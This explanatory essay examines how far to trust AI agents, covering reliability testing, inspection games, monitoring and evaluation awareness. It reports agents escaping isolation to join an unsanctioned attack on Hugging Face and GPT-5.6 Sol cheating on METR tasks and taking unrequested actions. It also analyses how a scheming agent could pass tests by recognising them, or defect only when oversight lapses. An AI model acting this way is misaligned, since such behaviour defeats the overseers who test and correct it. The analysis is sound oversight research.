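A hostile agent in the delegation example would turn down the easy tasks and claim the hard ones, giving up work it could do well just to make the person worse off. When a dishonest agent only wanted fees, as in the last section, she needed a probability of just 1/3 that the agent was honest to follow its reports. When a dishonest agent is hostile, she needs 0.6. If the true probability is 0.5 and dishonest agents only want fees, requiring 0.6 lowers her payoff by 0.25 per task.

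Agents can also be misaligned or mistaken without being hostile. Herrmann and colleagues' agent that valued money at its square root was still worth using, even though its values certainly differed from the truster's. A truster who assumed the worst and gave it an alignment probability of 0 would ignore it. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) distinguishes an expert who sometimes errs from one who deliberately misleads. Someone learning from an expert who sometimes errs still reaches the truth, but more slowly, while a deliberately misleading expert can lead the learner towards false beliefs.

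Dworczak and Smolin reply that misalignment can take many forms, and that their rule gives the highest payoff that can be guaranteed without assuming which form it takes. This is a good defence for the high-stakes decisions they have in mind. They also show that, with finitely many possible reports and kinds of private information, the truster could not guarantee herself more even if she knew a hostile adviser's strategy in advance. For routine work by an agent whose incentives are clear, she will usually do better by modelling those incentives.

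Fudenberg and Liang say in the 2025 version that they study only the two extremes to get clear results, and leave partly aligned AIs to future work. Their best case is also extreme, because it assumes that the data turn out to be as helpful as the limits allow. If the data in the 180-patient example were useless, even an aligned AI would choose its 30 patients at random, for an average of −3.3. They acknowledge that their model ties uncertainty about the AI to uncertainty about the data, and suggest separating the two.

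### What the truster must know about a better-informed agent

The size of the trust region depends on how often an aligned adviser would hold each opinion, which Dworczak and Smolin assume the truster knows. In the doctor's example, the region at an alignment probability of 0.75 is 0.36 to 0.64. If an aligned AI always knew whether the patient was sick, the region would widen to 0.25 to 0.75. So the doctor can't set the limits correctly without knowing how much the AI can tell from an x-ray, and she may be least able to judge an AI that can tell more from the image than she can. When she has only two options and no information of her own, she needs to know less, because only the totals G and L matter.

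As Fudenberg and Liang point out, the designer in their model doesn't have this knowledge. She needs to know only the share of each group who would benefit and the limits on what the data can reveal. But those limits are also claims about patterns that the AI may be able to find and she can't. To set a floor of 1/3, she must be sure that nothing in the data singles out patients with a lower chance than that.

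Fudenberg and Liang assume she has such a wide choice of data that she can find or construct a set with any limits she likes. They concede that these limits are abstract and suggest deriving achievable ones from the statistical properties of real data.

She could guarantee a floor by adding noise. If she replaced three quarters of the patients' records with records drawn at random from the whole group, no pattern in the data could indicate a chance below 1/3. But the noise would also impose a ceiling of 0.58. With 80 patients to treat, the best case would be +13 and the worst −27, for a score of about −12. No amount of this noise would make the AI worth using at η = 5/8. To get the one-sided limit that made it worthwhile, she would have to know which patterns indicate benefit and which indicate harm.

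## How much testing would show that an agent is reliable?

The person in the delegation example can check with only a few tests whether an agent meets her threshold of 0.7. If it completes all of nine test tasks, she has good evidence that it does, because an agent that succeeds 70 per cent of the time or less has at most a 4 per cent chance of doing this. But some work is worth delegating only if failures are very rare. If a failure left her 30,000 worse off instead of 7, and a success still gained her 3, her threshold would be 0.9999. She would then need about 30,000 tests without a failure to have similarly good evidence.

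### The parts of a reliability claim

The claim that an agent is reliable is too vague to test. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that a claim of dependability must be explicit, because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions.

A firm might make this claim about an agent that pays its bills: "On invoices from our current suppliers, the agent pays the wrong amount less than once in 10,000 times. We are 95 per cent confident of this, because it made no mistakes on a random sample of 30,000 of last year's invoices." The claim defines failure as paying the wrong amount, so it doesn't cover late payments or leaked bank details. It also states the conditions of use, a tolerated failure rate and a confidence level. The firm must also justify applying the test results to future use. Here it assumes that next year's invoices will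 resemble last year's and that it will keep using the version it tested.

The unit used to measure reliability also matters. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that flight-control failures are most likely at take-off and landing, so a failure rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour.

Engineers set out such claims and the evidence for them in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends them as one way for developers of the most advanced AI systems to explain why those systems are safe enough.

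OpenAI took up the idea in September 2026, when *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover training aligned behaviour, containment and monitoring, but not deployment. Most of the listed measures are practices, such as keeping tamper-proof records and automatically pausing a run after a serious alert, so a developer could follow them all and still not know how often its safeguards fail.

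In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move from one stage of development to the next.

### Tests without a failure

Suppose an agent fails each test with probability x, and no result affects another. It passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. The 95 per cent bound is the value of x at which this falls to 5 per cent:

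(1 − x)ⁿ = 0.05, so x = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 100 tests without a failure, the bound is about 3 per cent. To lower the bound to one failure in 10,000 tasks, the tester needs about 30,000 tests without a failure.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that confidence in this sense means that an agent with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. It doesn't mean that this agent has a 95 per cent probability of being good enough. Suppose that out of every 100 agents, one never fails and the other 99 fail slightly more than once in 10,000 tasks. The perfect agent and about five of the others will pass the test, so only about one in six of the agents that pass meets the target. If the tester instead starts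 from the flat prior of the Beta model, the probability that an agent that passes meets the target is close to 95 per cent.

The test also rejects many good agents. One that fails once in 20,000 tasks is twice as reliable as it needs to be, but has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 tests without a failure. For a 90 per cent chance, it would have to fail less than once in about 285,000 tasks. A tester who wants to allow one failure needs about 47,000 tests.

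Somebody also has to check the results, which takes 5,000 hours for 30,000 pieces of work at ten minutes each. If the assessor misses half of the failures, the same claim requires twice as many apparently clean runs.

### Failures too rare to test for

Critical systems in civil aviation must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Showing this by the 3/n rule takes 3 billion hours of operation without failure, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini note that the requirement is not excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

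In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a limit ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. They calculate that a system that just met this limit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

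Butler and Finelli then look for ways to shorten the test, such as running the system faster than it runs in use. This works for a system that has little to do. If it receives one input a day and a tester can try an input every tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years shrink to 1.3 years. Software agents can often work at many times human speed, which helps, but Butler and Finelli point out that deciding whether an answer is correct may take longer than producing it.

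Another approach is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli apply this to a program whose failure rate fell from 0.98 per input after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found a similar pattern in data from a command and control system, where the average time between failures rose by a factor of 3.6 while the total testing time rose by a factor of nearly 12. Common faults show up early, and later ones are rarer and take longer to find.

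Littlewood and Strigini also derive a rule for a tester who has no prior beliefs about a system. After t hours without a failure, she should give the system a 50% chance of running another t hours without one. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the probability that it will run a billion more without one is about one in a million. They conclude that a feasible test can make her confident of very high reliability only if she was nearly confident of it beforehand.

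### Using evidence from before the test

An assessor usually knows something about a system before testing it, but not enough to state a complete prior. She might be 99 per cent sure that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, but have no idea how bad it is otherwise. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that some uncertainty of this kind is inevitable. The 1 per cent doubt can affect the overall chance of failure more than the claim itself does. If the agent would fail every task when the claim is false, its chance of failing a given task is about 1 in 100.

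Conservative Bayesian inference combines a partial belief like this with test results. Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is no more than ε, the rate the developers aimed for. She wants to claim that it is no more than p, which is higher than ε. Many priors fit her belief, and the method uses the one that supports her claim least. In Zhao and colleagues' theorem, this prior allows only two possible failure rates. When there are no failures in n tests, the two rates are ε and one just above p, and Bayes' rule gives

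confidence in the claim ≥ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

For a claim of one failure in 10,000, with developers who aimed for one in 100,000, the number of clean tests needed to reach 95 per cent confidence is as follows:

| Prior confidence that the developers met their aim | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32,700 |
| 0.8 | 17,300 |
| 0.86 | 12,800 |
| 0.9 | 8,300 |

Strong prior evidence can therefore reduce the amount of testing required by more than two thirds, but weak evidence doesn't reduce it at all, because the method uses the worst case for everything the assessor doesn't specify.

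The evidence might be the developers' record. If their last five systems all met the aim, and the assessor had no earlier view, the formula from the Beta model gives a probability of 6/7, or 0.86, that the next one will too. Littlewood and Strigini warn that this assumes the new system resembles the old ones, and that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a better source of evidence for self-driving cars is a simple safety system that can stop the car when the more complex software goes wrong. Engineers can verify the safety system by conventional methods. The equivalent for the bill-paying agent would be a short program that blocks any payment larger than the invoice.

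Even with prior evidence, it isn't feasible to show by testing that an agent fails less than once in a billion hours. Nearly all of an assessor's confidence has to come from something other than the test. Even if she starts out 94.9 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 10 billion hours, she would need about 2,600 years of failure-free running to become 95 per cent confident that it is below one in a billion.

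A developer who cannot test a system fully can still limit how much depends on it while evidence builds up. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which the developer deploys a self-driving car in stages. At each stage, the assessor conservatively estimates the probability that the car will run without failure for a limited period. Each safe period supports a stronger prediction for the next. This keeps early exposure small, but the public bears some of the risk of the test.

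### Copies that fail together

Running many copies of an agent produces results quickly, but those results may be weaker evidence than the 3/n rule implies. The rule treats the 30,000 results from a thousand copies doing 30 tasks each as independent, but copies of one model have the same faults and may meet the same conditions. Suppose an event that makes every copy fail happens once in 1,000 days. A thousand copies running at the same time for three days accumulate 3,000 days of operation, but they have only a 0.3 per cent chance of meeting the event.

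In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined this unsanctioned attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had been exchanging messages. If each had decided independently, with a one in 1,000 chance of joining, only about one would have been expected to join. An estimate of how often an agent misbehaves on its own would have been a poor guide to what the group did.

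Dependence also weakens the common remedy of having several agents do the same work and taking a majority vote. If each of three agents fails with probability p and they fail independently, the majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.1 this is 2.8 per cent. If all three fail on the same tasks, the majority is wrong 10 per cent of the time, as often as a single agent.

Combining separately written versions of a program improves reliability less than one might expect. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 such versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others for everybody. Suppose no version fails on the easier half of the inputs and each version fails on 20 per cent of the rest. Each version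 then fails on 10 per cent of all inputs, but two versions fail together on 2 per cent instead of 1 per cent, even if their programmers never influenced each other.

The same problem affects layers of protection. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that the Hugging Face incident had shown why it should not rely on isolation alone, and that it now combines several safeguards. If three safeguards each missed 1 per cent of dangerous actions independently, only one dangerous action in a million would get past all three. But an agent skilled enough to escape its isolation may also be better than average at evading a monitor. The developer would therefore need to test the safeguards together, and Butler and Finelli show that such a test may reveal little. If two programs failed together once in 10 million hours, a tester could run them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure.

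Failures may also cluster, with one failure making the next more likely. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to this case by adding a separate probability that a run fails when the previous run failed. If that probability were 0.9, failures would come in groups of ten on average. The groups would be ten times rarer than single failures at the same overall rate, so a tester would need about 300,000 clean runs instead of 30,000.

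### Task length and repeated runs

The higher the success rate a truster demands, the shorter the tasks she can delegate. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It reports a 50 per cent time horizon for AI models, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, and an 80 per cent horizon, which is shorter. In a simple model of this relationship, the agent is equally likely to go wrong in every minute of work and cannot recover. Its chance of success on a task of length t is then 0.5^(t/h), where h is the 50 per cent horizon.

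If such an agent has a 50 per cent horizon of 10 hours, its 80 per cent horizon is 3.2 hours. It meets the threshold of 0.7 on tasks of up to 5.1 hours. The limit is about 9 minutes for 99 per cent success and 5 seconds for one failure in 10,000. If tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, the 80 per cent horizon is an even smaller fraction of the 50 per cent one, because the harder tasks cause failures early. The figures for high success rates are extrapolations, and a tester would still need the 30,000 runs without a failure to confirm a rate of one in 10,000.

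An average success rate also doesn't show how consistent an agent is over repeated runs. Suppose one agent has an 80 per cent chance of success on each attempt at any task, while another always succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks and always fails on the rest. A test with one run per task can't distinguish them. With five runs per task, the first agent succeeds every time on only 33 per cent of tasks, and the second on 80 per cent.

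The difference affects how a truster should use each agent. If she can recognise a bad result, she can ask the first agent to try again, and two attempts raise its chance of success to 96 per cent. Retrying doesn't help with the second agent, but she can rely on it for the tasks she has learned it can do. Repeated runs measure consistency well, but they are a poor substitute for testing a wide range of tasks. If an agent always gets the same result on the same task, ten runs on each of 3,000 tasks provide only as much evidence as 3,000 independent tests, so the bound is one failure in 1,000 rather than one in 10,000.

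### When the tasks or the agent change

A change in the mix of tasks can make an agent less reliable even if the agent stays the same. Suppose it fails on 5 per cent of unusual tasks and never on others. If unusual tasks make up one in 1,000 tasks during testing but one in ten after deployment, the agent's failure rate rises from one in 20,000 to one in 200.

Other people may change the mix on purpose. An agent that mishandles one invoice in a million looks extremely reliable in a random test, but a fraudster who discovers the fault can send only invoices of that kind. Testers can look for such faults by attacking the system themselves. OpenAI, for example, has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their isolated environment. The 3/n rule doesn't apply to these tests, because the attackers choose their attempts instead of sampling them from normal use. If they find no faults,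 how reassuring that is depends on their skill.

Some of the old evidence is still useful when conditions change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, study a self-driving car that has operated safely in winter and will now operate in summer. In their example, adverse situations make up 14 per cent of winter driving and 9 per cent of summer driving, so the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the car is at least as safe in summer. Even so, 1,000 safe winter runs replace only about 120 summer runs.

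The benefit may be smaller than reported. After 1,000 winter runs and 200 summer runs without a failure, the reported guaranteed confidence in the claim is about 0.90, but some priors that satisfy all the stated conditions give 0.85.

Their calculation assumes that the car's software doesn't change. If a developer updates the software, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires new tests to support a reliability claim. Littlewood and Strigini note that even a fix may introduce a new fault, and that the only way to become confident it hasn't is to run the program for a long time without seeing one. A developer who released a new version every month and tested each from scratch would need 1,000 clean runs a day until the next release to support a claim of one failure in 10,000 runs.

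All these calculations also assume that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use, which may be false if it can recognise that it is being tested.

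## How can an agent be checked when it can react to being checked?

If an agent behaves well only when it expects a check, its record on checked work is no evidence of how it behaves on the rest. The person relying on it can make her checks unpredictable. How often she then has to check depends on what each side stands to gain and lose.

### The inspection game

Suppose the person in the delegation example gives the agent tasks on which it can cheat, for instance by skipping part of the work. If it cheats and she doesn't notice, the agent gains 1 and she loses 20, the 10 that the task was worth plus another 10 in damage. She loses 1 whenever she checks, but a check always reveals cheating in time to prevent the whole loss of 20. If she catches the agent cheating, it loses 4.

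If she always checked, the agent would never cheat and she would be paying for nothing. If she never checked, the agent would always cheat and she ought to start checking. An equilibrium therefore requires both of them to choose at random. When she checks with probability q, cheating earns the agent an average of

(1 − q) × 1 − q × 4 = 1 − 5q.

This is zero at q = 0.2. If she checked less often, the agent would always cheat, and if she checked more often, it never would. When the agent cheats with probability x, she loses 20x on average by leaving a task unchecked and 1 by checking it. These losses are equal at x = 0.05. So in equilibrium she checks 20 per cent of tasks and the agent cheats on 5 per cent.

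A heavier penalty would not reduce the cheating. If the agent lost 9 instead of 4, she could halve her checks to 10 per cent, but the agent would still cheat on 5 per cent of tasks, because that rate depends only on her own costs. Lowering the cost of each check to 0.5 would reduce the rate to 2.5 per cent.

In equilibrium, she averages 8 per task, which is more than the 6 she gets by working alone but no more than she would get by checking everything. If she can commit to a checking rate just above 20 per cent, the agent never cheats and she averages almost 8.8. But once the agent has stopped cheating, each check looks like a waste of money, so the agent has to believe that she will keep paying for them. She could make her commitment credible by hiring an outside auditor on a fixed contract.

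All of this depends on the penalty. If an agent that she catches just ends up with 0, cheating earns it 1 − q on average, which is positive unless q = 1, so only constant checking deters it. This matters for software because it is not obvious what a program loses when someone catches it. Its developer can correct or replace it, but that prospect deters it only if its aims give it a reason to avoid being replaced.

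### How well people choose their checks

Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati, in *Game-theoretic Model of Trust to Infer Human's Observation Strategy of Robot Behavior* (2021), tested whether people find the right amount of checking for themselves. They asked 32 engineering graduate students to divide an hour between monitoring a delivery robot and marking exam papers for pay. The robot had to bring an employee coffee and a parcel, and could save a trip by carrying both on one tray, at the risk of spilling coffee on the parcel. The best policy was to monitor the robot for 32.7 per cent of the hour, or just under 20 minutes, which was barely enough to make two trips the better choice for the robot.

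In the first of five trials, 18 students chose cautiously and gave up pay to keep the robot on the safe plan. They saw their score after each trial, and by the last two trials most of their choices were fairly close to the best one. But 15 students who did well on average kept changing their strategy. They sometimes monitored too little, and the robot's riskier plan then cost them heavily.

Sengupta and colleagues conclude that supervisors need software to suggest a monitoring rate. The early caution was more sensible than this implies, because checking too little does much more harm than checking too much. In the inspection game, checking 30 per cent of tasks instead of 20 loses the supervisor an extra 0.1 per task, while checking only 10 per cent lets the agent cheat every time and loses her an extra 17.9. A supervisor who is unsure of the agent's payoffs should therefore check more often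 than her best estimate suggests. Software would also need those payoffs to recommend the exact optimum.

### Trust as reduced monitoring

A person may want to check an agent less as it proves reliable over a long relationship. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) bases its model of trust on this reduction in checking. *The evolution of trust as a cognitive shortcut in repeated interactions* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) measures trust by how often someone declines to pay for a check. This measure separates trust from cooperation, since a person can cooperate with a partner for years while checking everything the partner does. The sum sent in a trust game does not separate the two.

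In the basic model, two players meet for about 50 rounds and each round choose to cooperate or defect. They earn 1 each if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the other loses 1. Finding out what the partner did costs 0.25. The players follow one of these strategies:

- **Unconditional players** always cooperate or always defect, and never check.
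- **Tit-for-tat players** check every round and copy the partner's last move.
- **Trusters** start with tit-for-tat. Once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by three, they cooperate without checking in most rounds and check a random quarter of them. If a check reveals a defection, they go back to tit-for-tat for good.
- **Exploiters** also start with tit-for-tat, but defect in every round after they reach the same threshold.

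Two trusters each earn about 0.93 per round, while two tit-for-tat players each earn 0.75 because their checks reduce their payoffs.

Han and colleagues calculate how common each strategy becomes in a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing better. When checks are free, trusters and tit-for-tat players are both common. As the cost of checking rises towards 0.3, tit-for-tat players quickly disappear and trusters become the most common type. At higher costs, players who always defect take over, but the population still cooperates more than one without the two trust-based strategies.

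Exploiters do well when trusters check too rarely. After the third round of a 50-round game, a partner that kept cooperating with a truster would earn a payoff of 47. A partner that defected from then on would earn about 8 if the truster checked one round in four, 43 if she checked one in 25, and 61 if she checked one in 50. The penalty for defecting is the loss of her future cooperation, so it shrinks as fewer rounds remain. In games of about 20 rounds with stakes 1,000 times higher, Han and colleagues find that exploiters are by far the most common type and trusters almost vanish. When checking reduces payoffs only slightly but trusters rarely do it, having trusters in the population reduces cooperation, because without them tit-for-tat players would have been careful enough to keep exploiters out.

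Perret and colleagues extend the model to other games and to players who make mistakes. Tit-for-tat copes badly with mistakes because one accidental defection can start a long exchange of retaliation, whereas trusters don't notice most mistakes. In the basic game, trust raises cooperation most when players choose the wrong move 2 or 3 per cent of the time. In a Stag Hunt, where cooperating is best as long as the partner cooperates too, trust helps when players make mistakes but otherwise makes little difference. Perret, Han and colleagues (2026) report the same two benefits in *Formalising Trust as Reduced Monitoring in Human-AI Interaction* and discuss the implications for auditing AI systems.

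The 2025 paper compares the exploiter to a scheming AI, one that appears to share its developers' aims until they relax their oversight. But random checks work better against the model's exploiter than they would against an AI that defected only once. The exploiter defects in every round once the truster relaxes, so she catches it after four rounds on average. If it waited for one valuable opportunity and defected only then, she would have a one in four chance of checking that round.

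Some of the model's other assumptions disadvantage trusters. For example, exploiters know exactly when a truster will relax, which Han and colleagues describe as the worst case. The assumption that checks never miss a defection instead favours trusters. The players also all copy one another, whereas a company's software and its customers learn from different sources. Perret and colleagues suggest modelling people and AI agents as separate populations, with AI agents able to check using fewer resources.

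### What a passed test proves

Catching an agent during real use may be too late if a single failure is very costly. The alternative is to test it first.

Suppose the person thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an agent is misaligned. An aligned agent passes every test. A misaligned one passes when it recognises the test and fails when it doesn't. If it recognises each test with probability d, independently of the others, it passes ten with probability d¹⁰, and Bayes' rule gives

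P(misaligned | ten passes) = 0.1 × d¹⁰ / (0.1 × d¹⁰ + 0.9).

| Chance of recognising each test | Probability of misalignment after ten passes | Passes needed to bring it below 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 4 |
| 0.9 | 3.7% | 23 |
| 0.99 | 9.1% | 239 |
| 1 | 10% | No number is enough |

At a recognition rate of 0.99, the ten passes give her almost no information. The last column is also optimistic, because tests from one source tend to share the features that reveal they are tests. If an agent recognises one of them, it will probably recognise the rest, and 239 passes may then provide little more evidence than one.

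### Hiding whether a task is real

In *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, Chen and colleagues propose a way to make tests informative again. The person gives the agent tests that look exactly like the real task and prevents it from remembering earlier tests, either by resetting it each time or by running identical copies. The agent knows there will be N tests and perhaps one real task, but not which of these it is doing. It therefore has to behave well with the same probability, γ, in all of them.

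This puts a misaligned agent in a bind. It gains only by misbehaving on the real task, but if it misbehaves on a test it may never get that far. Suppose misbehaving on the real task is worth 4 to it and behaving well there is worth −1, compared with 0 if nobody ever uses it. If the person uses only agents that behave well in every test, it earns an average of

γᴺ × [4(1 − γ) − γ] = γᴺ × (4 − 5γ).

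The best choice for the agent is γ = 0.8 × N/(N + 1). With seven tests this is 0.7, so it passes all seven only 8 per cent of the time. A person who initially put the probability of misalignment at 10 per cent would lower it to 0.9 per cent after seven passes. More tests catch more misaligned agents, because γ never rises above 0.8 and the chance of passing them all shrinks towards zero. Chen and colleagues call this the screening effect. Testing also has a disciplining effect, since a misaligned agent that passes every test still behaves well on the real task 70 per cent of the time.

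They assume an agent so misaligned that it would rather not be used at all than behave well. The shirking agent from the trust game was less misaligned, since honest work still earned it half as much as shirking. Under the same rules, a single test that agent can't distinguish from the real task would make it work properly every time.

### What commitment adds

The delegation threshold is also a probability of 0.7, so after seven tests the person does equally well whether she uses an agent she knows to be misaligned or does the task herself. If 10 per cent of agents are misaligned, she averages 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 6 = 8.7 per task, the same as if she could see each agent's type.

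She can do slightly better if she can commit to a rule in advance. With a very large number of tests, she could promise to use any agent that behaves well in just under 80 per cent of them. A misaligned agent would then behave well almost exactly that often and be worth 7 to her instead of 6, which would raise her average to about 8.8. The rule would not work without commitment. If even misaligned agents were worth using, she would use every agent whatever the tests showed, so misaligned agents would have no reason to behave well.

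Commitment matters much more when the agent remembers its tests. The person can still keep it unsure whether it is being tested by drawing the number of tests at random. If she can commit to following the draw, a large enough range of possible numbers gives her the same results as before. Chen and colleagues prove that the tests are useless if she can't commit. At some point in the sequence, a misaligned agent would certainly misbehave on a real task. If she doubts the agent enough to want a test, she will refuse to use it at that point, even if the draw requires her to use it. In equilibrium she can do no better than decide on her prior alone. In the example, this means using every agent untested, for an average of 8.

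### When the agent partly recognises the test

An agent may pick up clues about whether a task is real. Chen and colleagues show that enough tests will expose almost every misaligned agent if each clue it might see in real use also appears in some of the tests. A misaligned agent has to misbehave after at least one kind of clue, or it would gain nothing from being used, and that clue will appear many times in a long enough series of tests.

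The number of tests needed can be very large. In one version of their model, it grows in proportion to τ/(1 − τ), where τ is the chance that a clue correctly identifies a test. That ratio is 9 when τ = 0.9 and 99 when τ = 0.99. Suppose the agent from the last example gets clues that are right 90 per cent of the time, both in tests and in real use. With ten tests, it misbehaves whenever a task looks real and passes all ten 35 per cent of the time. With 100 tests, it has to behave well on 68 per cent of the tasks that look real, and it still passes all 100 only 4 per cent of the time.

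The result fails if some clue appears only in real use. Suppose the agent sometimes knows for certain that a task is real and otherwise has no idea. If it is certain on more than one real task in five, its gains of 4 on those tasks outweigh its losses of 1 on the others. With enough tests, its best policy is to behave perfectly whenever it is unsure, so it will pass every test without being exposed, however many there are.

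So the method depends on how well the tester can simulate the work. Chen and colleagues add that she must be able to tell good behaviour from bad in a test, and that the test must have no real consequences. Writing a mathematical proof meets these conditions, but running a business for a year probably doesn't. They suspect that the most valuable tasks may often be the hardest to simulate and judge. They also note that repeatedly erasing an AI's memory may be unethical if AI systems turn out to have welfare.

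### How well current models recognise tests

Researchers now measure evaluation awareness, an agent's ability to tell that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 language models to identify which of 746 transcripts came from tests (413) and which from real use (333). Its score, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript from real use. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1.

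The models' scores ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). In each of the three commercial families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the newest model tested scored highest. Li and colleagues build on an earlier study by Needham and colleagues (2025), which found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

These scores don't translate directly into the recognition rate d, because a model that labels tasks as tests more readily will recognise more tests but also mistake more real tasks for tests. Suppose its ratings of tests and of real tasks follow bell curves of equal width. At an AUROC of 0.89, a model that recognises 99 per cent of tests would also mistake 72 per cent of real tasks for tests. At 0.95, it would still mistake half of them. A misaligned agent with this level of awareness could pass most tests only by behaving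 well on much of its real work too, which is the disciplining effect again.

Small differences between models' scores mean little. Li and colleagues found that real conversations written by Claude models looked more genuine to every judge than those written by GPT or Gemini models, so a model's score depends on which models wrote the conversations used in the test. A poorly worded question can also lower a score by up to 0.08, whereas the two newest OpenAI models in the study differed by only 0.03.

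The study also measures how well models recognize a test when asked, which may differ from how well they do so unprompted. Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper bound on spontaneous recognition, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot it otherwise. This assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody has verified.

Some models also mention being tested without being asked about it. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs on some tests. They also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report published with the model, in which the rate at which the model mentioned being evaluated rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. These figures are lower bounds on how often the models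 recognise a test, since a model can do so without mentioning it.

Recognising a test appears to affect how a model behaves. When several teams altered the internal signals that correspond to this recognition, the models' behaviour on safety tests changed. Recognition may make a model look safer than it is, but Li and colleagues point out that a model may also behave worse in a test because it has worked out that its actions there have no real consequences.

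### Testing on real conversations

Building tests from real use can make them harder to recognise. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes how the company had its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write a new final reply in past ChatGPT conversations with an older model, GPT-5.5. An automated system then labelled the replies that broke OpenAI's rules. From these labels, OpenAI predicted, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy.

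OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the results with that model's actual record. The simulated rates were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real ones, with larger errors for rarer problems. This is good evidence that the method works for ordinary conversation. But the check covered only the final reply in text conversations, so it doesn't show how the model behaves during long tasks where it can take actions.

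The rest of each conversation still contains traces of the older model. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the last messages in a conversation and found that the model that wrote the original still affected whether it looked real. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models, as OpenAI did.

### When the agent cheats on the test

An agent can also react to a test by exploiting it. METR (2026) encountered this when estimating GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 per cent time horizon. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

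The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts. The last column gives the longest task that would meet the delegation threshold under the previous section's simple model of task length.

| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval | Longest task at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 5.8 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 37 hours |
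| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Over 138 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Excluding the runs with cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR believes, based on other test results and the long-term trend, that the model's software and research abilities are not far beyond those of rival models.

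The first row is the most relevant to a person deciding whether to delegate, because she wants the work done within the rules. Its estimate is too high if METR missed any cheating, since missed cheating counts as success. It may also be too low for her work, because METR thinks the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how much a model cheats, and the same model might cheat less on her tasks. She still has some reason for caution, because in OpenAI's own tests GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that the user hadn't asked for, although it rarely did so.

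METR draws some reassurance from how openly the model misbehaved. OpenAI had noticed and reported several incidents, which suggests that it would also notice something worse. But if a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. In the earlier calculation, a better record might mean that fewer agents are misaligned or that d has risen, and we can't tell which from the record alone.

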